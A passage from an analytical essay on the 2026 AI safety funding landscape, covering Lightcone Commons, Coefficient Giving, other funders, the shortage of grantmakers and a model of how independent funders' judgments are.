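The eight donors on the list contributed about $24 million, but the round depended heavily on two of them, Moskovitz and Tallinn. Without Moskovitz, the other six would have put in about $9.3 million, just short of the amount Tallinn's condition required. If Tallinn had held to that condition, losing Moskovitz's fifth of the money would have shrunk the round by more than 60%. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men have a lot of money invested in AI companies, so a crash could hurt both at once.

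The round grew after the launch, and by November the platform's forecast was $45 million, which would have made Tallinn's condition much easier to meet. Lightcone Commons had settled the first round's grants by mid-November. Its *Apply for funding* tells applicants that funders choose whether to disclose their grants and evaluators choose whether to disclose their funding orders, so a public list of the grants may be incomplete. Moskovitz had said he would give $10 million over the first year if this round went well.

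Seven evaluators had agreed to take part at launch, including Habryka, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Evaluators don't have to read every application, which is the platform's main answer to the overload at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Someone who knows interpretability can rank only the interpretability projects. Staff rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it, and evaluators get AI tools to help them sort applications. An application outside every evaluator's speciality may get only a quick look from the staff. One commenter on the launch post asked whether the staff's criteria would end up shaping where the money goes.

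Habryka also decides who may evaluate, unless a funder brings someone in. Funders can therefore get round his selection, but a researcher can't. This gives one organisation considerable influence over whose judgment is on offer, even though it has no power to block a grant. (It can decline to process one through its own legal entities, in which case the funder can pay the grantee directly.)

Habryka estimates that using the platform takes two or three hours for a funder who brings a trusted evaluator, about ten for one who has to choose an evaluator, and about fifty for one who wants to pick projects directly. Funders can pay from a donor-advised fund, where many Anthropic employees keep their charitable money. Someone with a demanding job can manage ten hours, but that may not be enough to get to know more than a couple of evaluators, so busy newcomers could all defer to the same well-known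 ones.

Funds can also join the platform by having their staff serve as evaluators. The staff keep their usual way of making decisions, share costs with others, and read applications they would not otherwise have received. Some donors use the platform to start a narrower fund. The nonprofit Ought sponsors an Epistemics Fund, and everyone who applies to it is also considered in the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. A new donor with an unusual interest can therefore fund it without first building an application system.

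The S-process has been slow. A round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months. Lightcone Commons plans to run a round every three months, with decisions about two months after the deadline, and Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027. Some funders also give individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of these individuals gives a project $10,000 now, the first $10,000 awarded to the project in the next round goes back into that individual's budget. If the project is awarded less than that, it still keeps the original grant, but the individual's budget is not fully repaid.

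Funders must pay within two months after a round closes, or Lightcone Commons bars them from all future rounds. But they can join or leave between rounds, and they commit nothing in advance. The interpretability researchers could get their whole $300,000 from one round, but no one on the platform could tell them whether funding would be available a year later.

### Advisers, small teams and regrantors

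Longview Philanthropy is the largest of the alternatives, but most of its money depends on the decisions of individual clients. If five clients fund a group, any one of them could stop without the others. But all five grants depend on Longview's assessment, and if that changed, the group might lose several of them in the same year.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) works much like a Coefficient fund, but a separate team makes its decisions. It gives enough to be the main funder of a typical-sized research group. It also passes some of its money to other decision-makers, including grantmakers on Manifund and a British government programme.

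Macroscopic also relies on its own team and rarely answers unsolicited proposals. An exception was its joint call with the Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, with a final decision within eight weeks. Applicants could reach both funders with one application, but because Astralis ran the call, a group it rejected had little reason to expect a second review from Macroscopic.

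EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, is one of the smaller funds. Its starting money would pay for roughly two dozen grants at the old fund's average size, each enough to give an individual researcher a few months to test an idea. Both funds belong to the same charity, so legal caution may eventually influence the new managers' choices too.

Manifund spreads decisions among more people than one would guess from its $8 million in expected grants. Donors can pick projects themselves, and a regranting programme gives chosen individuals budgets to spend without a committee. Regranting suits small early grants, because one person can decide within days about a researcher they already know, but it suits large grants less well because nobody else has to check the reasoning.

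Regranting has a troubled precedent in the FTX Future Fund, which gave budgets to many individuals in 2022. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suspects that a similarly "freewheeling" period has begun and asks what Lightcone Commons could do to make it go better. Young is concerned with the quality of the grants rather than the fraud at FTX. One regrantor with $50,000 can do limited harm or good, but if ten large new donors each appointed twenty regrantors, those regrantors would direct a sizeable part of the field's funding with very little review.

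### Pooling money with governments and companies

Public bodies can also separate donors from funding decisions. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads, has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI reports that OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, and the project's other partners include Microsoft, AISTOF and the Australian government. The first call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and chose 60.

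Researchers can therefore get money that came partly from OpenAI without persuading OpenAI that their work is worth doing. Few could fund their work with it for long. Even if the whole £27 million went to the first 60 grantees, they would receive an average of £450,000 each. That would cover the interpretability group's next year, but a programme of this kind funds individual projects and assesses each new proposal afresh.

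Agencies that fund university science also use their own reviewers. When Open Philanthropy contributed to the National Science Foundation's AI safety programme, the agency put proposals through its usual academic review, so people with little connection to the existing safety funders judged them. The review probably also favoured work that professors already consider respectable, which may not help someone outside a university with an unorthodox agenda.

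The AI Safety Fund shows that the number of backers is a poor measure of a fund's strength. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with four philanthropic partners, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts their combined contribution at just over $10 million. The Meridian Institute managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The eight backers, some of them among the richest companies in the world, gave the fund less in total than Coefficient gave FAR.AI in one year, and none of them had to make up the difference when the others held back.

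### Who could take over as main funder

A main funder has to supply at least half of a group's budget. Few funders would put much more than a tenth of a year's grants into one organisation. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution was about 16% of what it expects to give in 2026, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest recommendation in 2025 was 6% of the round. If a tenth is the limit, a fund can be the main funder of a group whose budget is up to a fifth of the fund's annual giving.

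| Fund | Who decides | Expected grants in 2026 | Largest yearly budget it could half fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview | Each client, on its advice | $200 million | $40 million |
| Macroscopic | Its own team | Up to $100 million, all causes | $20 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluators, subject to the two donors | $64 million | $13 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Each funder, usually through evaluators | $45 million | $9 million |
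| AISTOF | Its own team | $40 million | $8 million |
| Manifund | Individual donors and regrantors | $8 million | $1.6 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | Its own team | About $1 million to start | $200,000 |

Every fund in the table except the last could cover the interpretability researchers' $300,000 a year. If Coefficient dropped them, they would need to find one grantmaker who liked the new plan. The S-process would give them more chances than the other designs, because it has more evaluators they could convince individually. Those extra chances help less if the evaluators often agree with each other and with Coefficient.

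Only Longview is large enough to fund a group that spends $30 million a year, and several of its clients would have to agree. Such a group could instead combine smaller grants, but Moskovitz is a major donor to both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, so both would have less to give if he left the field.

The length of a grant matters as much as its size. Some of Coefficient's large grants cover two or three years, which lets grantees hire people who want a stable job. A panel that ranks every project again each year or quarter can't easily offer that stability. It can move money quickly to a better idea, but this makes it risky for a grantee to rely on its support to hire staff. A donor who wants to end a group's dependence on Coefficient would have to promise support for a similar period, either directly or by committing a budget to several rounds in advance.

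## The shortage of people who can evaluate grants

Evaluator panels, pooled funds and regranting programmes all need people who can tell a promising research project from a weak one. Few people do this work, and their number grows much more slowly than the money. The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge roughly tripled between March and November 2026. Coefficient Giving's programme staff for global catastrophic risks, who include its AI grantmakers, grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year, according to a former employee who compared archived staff lists. In 2025 alone, Coefficient's AI safety commitments more than doubled.

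A donor who can't find a new evaluator will probably use an established one or leave the money where it is. Either way, a researcher whom Coefficient has rejected has nowhere new to apply.

### How many evaluators there are

Coefficient's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators in November 2025. Mendel, a member of the team, wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. Coefficient later counted $157 million across more than 200 grants for 2025, which would be more than one grant a week for each of three investigators.

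Longview had six AI grantmakers in the same month. In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient estimated that the whole field had 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent people investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it.

| | Grantmakers | Grants in 2025 | Per grantmaker in 2025 | Per grantmaker in 2026, if staffing stayed the same |
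|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's technical team | 3 | $157 million | $52 million | unknown |
| Longview | 6 | $60 million | $10 million | $33 million |
| Main AI safety funders | 30–60 | $566 million | $9–19 million | $31–62 million |

Staffing has not stayed the same, but it has probably not kept up. Holding the field's average at its 2025 level would have taken about 100 to 200 grantmakers in 2026. In September, Coefficient Giving said it was hiring aggressively and had recruited Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, but that staff time was still the main limit on its impact. A month earlier, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reported that several funders were worried about finding enough people. It argued that the field would need dozens more grantmakers even if giving only doubled from its 2026 level. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity, and Coefficient is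 its main funder.)

### Why hiring is slow

Coefficient looks for people who already know the field well and could succeed as researchers. Most such people would rather do research. When Coefficient made Mendel an offer, it told him that he was the only candidate left and that it had nobody else to ask.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) describes the same problem from the employer's side. Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, says it routinely hires fewer people than planned. In May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. He expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He says that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

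Lowering the hiring standard would fill the posts faster. Mendel expected Coefficient to lower it slightly but feared that going much further would do diffuse, long-term harm. Grantmaking is also hard to supervise. A manager can read a researcher's paper before it comes out, but checking a grantmaker's judgment can mean repeating much of the investigation.

Age is less of an obstacle. Muehlhauser names four people who joined his team during or soon after university and directed large sums within 18 months. (A commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.) But junior staff need experienced managers, so Coefficient can take on only a few at a time.

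The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted in reply that a lack of staff could explain the unspent money. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund's temporary evaluators give millions to such groups after a month or two of work. He argued that if they do it well, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and that if the work is too hard for them, the fund may be doing harm.

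Muehlhauser answered that a good group can lack money for several reasons. It may want money from other funders, which is scarcer than Coefficient's. It may be able to use more money, but less effectively than Coefficient's other grantees. It may have found a use for more money since its last grant, or it may be waiting in Coefficient's queue. More staff at Coefficient would shorten the queue and allow more frequent reviews. But some groups want a second funder, and that would take more evaluators elsewhere.

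### Where busy donors turn

Suppose an Anthropic engineer has $20 million in a donor-advised fund and a few hours a month to decide where to give it. She could hire her own grantmaker, but she would be looking for the same people Coefficient struggles to find. Coefficient will advise her for free. By May 2026 it was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, and Muehlhauser said some of them had billions to give.

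When Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz began giving, there was "really no infrastructure for donors like us", Tuna recalled in an interview with Stanford PACS. So they helped build what became Coefficient, and intended other donors to share it. Today's donors have less reason to build their own organization because they can use Coefficient.

Foundations that do want their own staff can recruit from existing grantmakers. The former Coefficient employee behind the estimate of 30 to 60 now works at the Astralis Foundation, and drafted its joint call with Macroscopic for work on middle powers. That move added nobody to the field, but it did shift some decisions from the largest funder to a much smaller one. (Whether someone trained at Coefficient will decide differently elsewhere is a separate question.)

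### Did quality hold up as the team grew?

Mendel says that Coefficient's technical team roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, and that "we think" the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team made about three times as many grants of every quality, from mediocre to excellent. That would make hiring far more valuable than if the extra money had gone only to projects that had just missed the cut.

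The evidence for this is thin. Mendel offers only the team's own impression and one example. Jason Gross had asked for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something more ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that code does what it should. They founded Theorem, which got into the startup accelerator Y Combinator and raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. Both say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

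The story shows that a grantmaker can change what people attempt. But investors' enthusiasm doesn't measure how much a company reduces the risk from AI, and one success can't show that the average held steady over 200 grants. Most of the 2025 grants were also too recent to have produced results. Mendel was writing to attract applicants, and at least one later essay repeated his claim without the words "we think". In a better test, outside experts would grade a random sample of grants from both years without knowing which year each came from.

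One plausible reason to agree with Mendel is that new staff can find good projects their colleagues would have missed. Another Coefficient grantmaker commented that, without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in interpretability and theory, because the commenter knew those areas less well.

Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at what was then Open Philanthropy, agreed that staffing had held the work back. But when his team looked into what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. Mendel responds that grantmakers help create such projects, which takes more time than choosing among existing ones. In *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers*, the former employee who counted the field's grantmakers said that investigations across the field seemed to have become less rigorous over the past year. Some of the growth may therefore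 come from less thorough checking.

### A rough ceiling

The adviser who proposed the replacement test also doubts that any large organisation can more than double its grants in a year. GiveWell gave $418 million in 2025 and Coefficient gave over $1 billion, so if that is right, together they could give at most about $2.8 billion the next year, across all causes. Nan Ransohoff forecasts $37 billion a year in new giving. Even if the two organisations doubled their grants every year, they would need five years to reach that.

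The sum counts some money twice, because Coefficient pays for many of GiveWell's grants. The doubling rule is only a rule of thumb. Coefficient's overall giving is on course to stay within it, rising from a little over $1 billion to about $2 billion in 2026, even though its AI safety commitments are set to nearly triple.

GiveWell may break the rule too. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that on July 23, 2026, Coefficient raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. Even without other donors, that is more than twice what GiveWell gave in 2025. If GiveWell can't find enough good grants, some of the money will have to wait or go elsewhere. GiveWell has promised to tell donors if it has so much funding that they could give more effectively elsewhere.

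The limit is therefore less strict than the adviser's figure suggests. But to exceed it, grantmakers must direct more money with each decision, get outside help, or both.

### Larger grants

Approving $100 million doesn't take a hundred times as long as approving $1 million. As of September 2026, Coefficient had made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in that year alone.

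The largest grant in AI safety went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it gets a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. It is worth slightly more than everything Coefficient Giving's technical team gave in 2025, which took more than 200 decisions.

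Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution wants to raise larger sums from a mixture of sources once it has shown that partly automated alignment research works. But by making a grant this large, Coefficient also hands over some decisions. Resolution's leaders will choose which of their research areas to expand, and the base includes a small budget for regranting, partly to alignment researchers outside the organisation. A researcher whom Coefficient had rejected might get a job or a small grant from Resolution, but would have to convince people whom Coefficient chose.

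Scarce staff time also puts small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose an investigator has time for one more case this month, either a $50 million expansion or the $300,000 request from the four interpretability researchers. Even if the researchers would do twice as much good per dollar, the expansion would do about 80 times as much good in total. If the money would otherwise sit unspent, she should choose the expansion.

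### New organisations

Coefficient is also trying to create organisations that could use large sums. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety projects. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding:

| Level | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and a team over 9 to 18 months |
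| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and grow an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Start with an exceptional team, or expand a proven organisation |

Founders can propose their own ideas or ones from Coefficient's list. Promising candidates submit a proposal and then pitch it to Coefficient's staff in a short meeting, though especially strong candidates can go straight to the pitch. Founders who make quick progress can ask for the next level after as little as three months. Coefficient does not expect to answer everyone, and it automatically filters out proposals that have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems flag as AI-written.

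To widen the search, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* offers a bounty for successful referrals and describes a programme of talent scouts. Scouts can bring in founders the staff don't know, but the staff still decide who gets the money.

Muehlhauser says that commissioning an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant or judging an application. Someone has to identify a gap, work out what kind of organisation could fill it, and persuade a founder to leave another job. To make time for this, Coefficient closed an open call for AI governance proposals. People with ideas that Coefficient hadn't thought of lost one way to seek funding, although Tailwind later opened another.

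In the short run, commissioning makes the field more dependent on Coefficient, which may supply a new group's first funding and sometimes its central idea. Later, it could reduce that dependence. Coefficient hopes that a larger field will be ready to use new donors' money when it comes, and those donors will find it easier to support an organisation with a track record than to start one.

### New grantmakers

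Training more grant evaluators could make funding less concentrated, but few programmes offer this training. 80,000 Hours names two: Ambitious Impact's course in philanthropy, and Constellation's Astra Fellowship, which has included projects linked to grantmaking. Otherwise, it advises people to build up knowledge in another AI safety job first, which can take years.

The effect depends on which funders the new people join. Suppose ten of them each direct $30 million of new money a year. If all ten join Coefficient, its share of the main funders' expected 2026 total rises from 54% to 60%. If all ten join other funders, its share falls to 46%.

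Coefficient has an advantage in attracting grant evaluators. 80,000 Hours notes that a junior grantmaker elsewhere probably won't move $30 million a year, though even a few million can pay dozens of people for several years. People who want to direct as much money as possible will therefore tend to prefer Coefficient, which already directs the most. A new donor could offset this by giving a recruit a large budget from the start, but would have to trust someone with little experience.

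Part-time grantmaking might bring in people who won't leave research. A critic of Coefficient who commented on Mendel's post had sent the funder a list of about ten potential grantmakers. Many of them didn't want to give up their current work entirely but would consider regranting. Recruiting them part-time could add evaluators within months, but would take time away from their research.

Prizes need fewer evaluators per dollar, because judges check results instead of plans. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spaceflight, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. An AI safety prize would need a goal that judges could verify, and such a goal is hard to set for problems researchers still disagree about. A prize would also do little to help the four interpretability researchers, who need salaries before they have results.

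### Money that waits

If none of this happens fast enough, donors can leave their money in donor-advised funds. In the earlier illustration, Anthropic's founders give AI safety $1.1 billion a year. Distributing that would take 11 new grantmakers if each handled $100 million a year, or 37 if each handled $30 million, which is more than the low estimate for the whole field.

Coefficient argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. But donors who wait can still back a grantmaker who hasn't started yet, an option they lose by paying into Coefficient's pool and handing over the decision.

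Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees have most of their shares locked up until spring 2027, so would-be grantmakers have a few months to set up before much of that money can move. Those who are ready in time will have an advantage, because a busy donor who is satisfied with one grantmaker has little reason to look for another.

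## When two funders' judgments are independent

A second grantmaker helps a rejected researcher only if it might decide differently. All grantmakers make mistakes, because the value of the research they fund may not be clear for years. If the second tends to make the same mistakes as the first, applying to it adds little to the researcher's chances.

### Separate money, separate bodies, different opinions

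A funder's error on a project is the gap between what the funder thinks the project is worth and what it is really worth. Two funders judge independently when knowing one funder's error does not help predict the other's.

Suppose Coefficient Giving undervalues the four interpretability researchers' new plan. If its investigator undervalues the plan because of a bad experience with the researchers' last grant, other funders are no more likely than usual to undervalue it. But if the investigator relied on a famous professor who dismisses the whole approach, and other funders consult the same professor, they will probably undervalue the plan too.

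Funders with separate money don't always judge applications separately. AISI names fifteen organisations that have backed the Alignment Project, nine at its launch in July 2025 and six that joined later. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. The project has one selection process, so an applicant it rejects gets a single decision on behalf of all fifteen.

Legal separation doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. The Effective Institutions Project, which advises donors, is legally independent of Coefficient. But Open Philanthropy's *Effective Institutions Project AI Governance Work* records a grant of $400,000 over two years towards the project's fundraising, philanthropic advising, research and outreach. An adviser partly funded by the main funder may hesitate to contradict that funder, even if nobody asks for deference.

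Two funders can also reach different judgments when their money comes from the same source. Coefficient pays for FAR.AI's grants to academics, but the experts who nominate candidates may know researchers whom Coefficient's staff have never met.

Differences of opinion are also a poor guide to whether two funders' judgments are independent. Two funders may disagree about whether AI will escape human control and still both reject a group because they heard the same false rumour about its director. Funders who hold the same views may misjudge different projects because they talk to different people.

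### What several judges are worth

Suppose n funders each estimate a project's value. Their errors are equally large on average, and the average correlation between any two funders' errors is r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of the n estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure how widely errors spread. If each funder's error has variance v, the average of m independent estimates has variance v/m, and the average of n correlated estimates has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

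Five funders with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent ones, fewer than two funders with a correlation of 0.1, who count as about 1.8. Adding more funders to the first group hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.6 the formula never exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so the group would not match the pair however large it grew.

Researchers need only one funder to say yes, however, not a good average. If each funder wrongly refuses 40% of good projects, three independent funders will all refuse a good project 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Three funders who always make the same decisions will all refuse it 40% of the time, as one would.

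For cases in between, suppose funders reach the same verdict on some fraction of good projects, because they rely on the same evidence, and judge the rest independently. The correlation between their refusals then equals that fraction. The table shows how often all the funders refuse the same good project.

| Number of funders | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
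| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 10% | 27% | 40% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 24% | 40% |

If the interpretability researchers' plan is good and one funder has refused it, an independent second funder would accept it 60% of the time. If the two funders' judgments had a correlation of 0.6, the second would accept it only 24% of the time.

The average correlation between funders can understate how much one independent funder helps researchers whom the others reject. Suppose four of five funders always agree and the fifth judges independently. Six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other four have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.6. A good project goes unfunded only if both the group of four and the fifth funder reject it, which happens 16% of the time, whereas the formula gives 24%.

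The model leaves out how accurate each funder's judgments are. A funder who decided by coin toss would make errors independent of everyone else's, and would fund half of the good projects that others reject, along with half of the bad ones. The model also assumes that any approval brings enough money, but a small fund can't sustain a large group. And it covers only good projects, though extra funders also give harmful ones more chances to get funded.

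A bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure r directly, because that would require knowing each project's true worth. The correlation probably also varies by subject, so funders could disagree about mainstream interpretability work but all misjudge an unfamiliar agenda. Outsiders can still examine whether funders share the things that would lead them to make the same mistakes.

### Grantmakers who work for several funders

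New funders tend to recruit from existing ones, as Astralis did from Coefficient. Lowe Lundin, who led the AI grantmaking programme at Astralis, now heads the Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds. Caleb Parikh advises the new fund and led the one it replaces. Longview Philanthropy's *Dr Tyler John* describes John as the leader of its grantmaking on governing AI and other new technologies. He now runs a fund at the Effective Institutions Project.

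OpenAI announced that Jacob Trefethen, the OpenAI Foundation's best-known recruit, was joining from Coefficient, where he had overseen more than $500 million in grants to science and health. He runs the foundation's work on life sciences and disease, so his hiring matters less to AI safety than it might seem. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads its work on AI resilience.

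The OpenAI Foundation has also advertised for a "founding grantmaker" to fund independent testing, industry standards and research on controlling AI models (*Program Officer, AI Model Safety*). Manifund estimates that the foundation is the field's second-largest funder in 2026. If the new grantmaker comes from Coefficient, the two largest funders may rely on many of the same contacts. If the foundation promotes someone from OpenAI, that person will probably make different errors from Coefficient's, but perhaps the same ones as OpenAI.

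Grantmakers who move to another funder take along their contacts and their sense of what a good proposal looks like, though they may have left because they disagreed with their old employer. These moves could spread errors from one funder to another, but no public record compares what the grantmakers approved before and after they moved, so we can't tell how far this has happened.

The overlap is more direct when one person serves several funds. When Lightcone Commons launched, Parikh led both the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and was one of the platform's seven evaluators, according to *Lightcone Commons*. His two funds accounted for a sixth of the money donors had tentatively offered for the first round, and they are listed as separate funders.

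JueYan Zhang runs AISTOF. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* also lists Zhang as a speculation grantor at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, who makes quick grants ahead of a funding round. In 2025 the fund's guidance suggested that an application needed one of these grants before the main evaluators would consider it, although they can now consider applications without one. According to Zhang's Manifund profile, Zhang also chairs the investment committee at Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give, and sits on the board of the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

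Zhang can't keep anyone out of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because another speculation grantor can back the applicant and the fund's panels make their own decisions. But a researcher whom AISTOF has refused may have the same person judge their next application. When one person holds several roles, funders avoid repeating some investigation, though the field's list of funders looks more varied than it is.

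### Sharing advice and evaluations

Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety donors, some of whom may never hear a contrary opinion. It says it is glad to have "more independent advisory capacity" in the field, and it refers donors to Longview and AISTOF. But it chooses whom to introduce, so a donor is unlikely to meet a grantmaker whose views Coefficient's staff think foolish.

Lightcone Commons shares both applications and opinions, which have different effects. It has imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and a site called grantmaking.ai, so a researcher who applied to one of these can reach several new judges without writing another application. Sharing applications gives the researcher more chances of being funded without making the judges' errors more alike.

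Sharing opinions can make judgments less independent. Every funder and evaluator on the platform can see an evaluator's funding orders unless that evaluator changes the setting. The platform encourages evaluators to publish their reasoning and debate it, and Habryka expects funders to direct less money through those who never do. In later rounds, evaluators will also see earlier comments about returning applicants, so one harsh early comment could count against a research group in several rounds.

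Discussion also corrects mistakes. An evaluator who knows that a team has abandoned its last two projects should tell the others. Suppose three evaluators who work alone each wrongly refuse 40% of good projects, and discussion halves that rate but makes them unanimous. Each evaluator is now much more accurate, but all three refuse a good project 20% of the time, compared with 6.4% when they worked apart. Discussion would have to cut the error rate to 6.4% to leave applicants no worse off.

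Evaluators could get some of both benefits by recording their own estimates before they read anyone else's. Funders could then see where evaluators initially disagreed and ask why some changed their minds.

### Shared beliefs about the main risks

In a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone setting up an advisory service for donors argued that funders make uncorrelated bets only if they differ in both structural position and worldview. A person giving their own money can support lobbying or a controversial campaign without protecting an institution's reputation or satisfying other donors. According to the essay, the largest funders see the danger as people losing control of advanced AI, and this view shapes even their policy grants. A grantmaker more worried about concentrated political power or near-term misuse would choose different projects.

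There is a good reason to want both. A donor who is free to fund lobbying but shares Coefficient's beliefs will probably pick the lobbyists Coefficient would have picked. A grantmaker with unusual beliefs who works for a cautious foundation may find the right group and be unable to pay it. (The author's planned service would have supplied what the essay recommends.)

Existing funders vary more than the essay suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track already backs work against concentrated power. In his launch post, Habryka describes Jaan Tallinn's giving as intellectually diverse, with grants for longevity research and for campaigns to give rivers legal rights. The Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists five areas for the fund that Tyler John manages. One is avoiding concentrations of power, but the others are alignment research, technology for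 limiting dangerous capabilities and verifying treaties, defences against pandemics, and the talent and infrastructure for all of this. Much of that list resembles what Coefficient funds.

This is partly because few funders are new. Manifund observed in its bulletin that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new converts. People who came to the subject through the same small community are likely to have read the same arguments and to trust the same experts.

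Many of Anthropic's employees may become donors with similar beliefs. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a forum discussion, raised the worry that their opinions would be correlated, most obviously in favour of Anthropic. A commenter there suggested that people who think only a global ban on superintelligent AI would be safe mostly don't join AI companies, and that those who do may change their minds under their colleagues' influence. Thousands of accounts could then represent fewer independent judgments than their number suggests, at least on whether to support a ban. The same employees might disagree a great deal on questions that don't divide Anthropic's staff from everyone else, such as which interpretability method is best.

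### When Coefficient moved too slowly

The best-documented case for having a second funder judge grants independently concerns technical safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports that the organisation, now Coefficient, committed roughly $50 million to such research in 2024 and later concluded that it had moved too slowly. It had struggled to hire senior staff, failed to find an outside expert to lead the work, and been disappointed by its earlier technical grants. It had also been slow to see that better AI models were making safety research more productive, since researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

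AISTOF had been making grants since September 2023, and Coefficient was later glad that some of them had gone to technical work.

A fund that had been through neither Coefficient's failed search nor its disappointing grants had less reason to hold back. The two funders' errors were independent in this respect, even though AISTOF shares Coefficient's broad aim of reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The forum essay is therefore too strict in asking for both a different position and a different worldview. A separate team with its own history can catch mistakes that come from hiring or from a bad experience, but it is less likely to catch a mistake about which risks matter, because it probably shares that mistake.

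AISTOF was too small to make up for Coefficient's delay. The Schmidt Sciences profile, an earlier source, puts AISTOF's total grants at just over $7 million, some of which went to governance and other work. Manifund's later *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that the fund had raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants. Coefficient's technical grants rose by $111 million in 2025 alone. AISTOF could fund some researchers in the meantime, but most of the extra money came only when Coefficient changed its mind.

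It is also hard to tell how much good AISTOF's early grants did. Coefficient didn't name any group that it had wrongly turned down and AISTOF had funded. Coefficient praised AISTOF in an article meant to attract new donors, but it also admitted an expensive mistake there, which makes its account more credible.

### What overlapping grants can reveal

A researcher could look for conformity in public grant records by using Manifund's *Trace* to count the groups that two funders have both supported, but a simple count would be hard to interpret. No overlap rate for the whole field appears to be public.

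Suppose 100 of 400 applicants deserve funding. Two funders each support 60% of the deserving applicants and 10% of the others, and their errors are independent. Each funds 90 applicants, and 39 get money from both. That is almost twice the 20 or so that would if the funders chose at random, simply because both are fairly good at recognising quality. The main reply to critics who treat agreement as a sign of conformity is that good evidence leads separate judges to the same groups, and this reply is correct.

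A low count of shared grantees can also mislead, by making two funders' judgments look more independent than they are. If Coefficient has already given a group all the money it can use, an evaluator at another funder who admires the group has no reason to add more, so two funders with identical opinions could have few grantees in common. Records of rejected applications would help, but funders rarely publish them.

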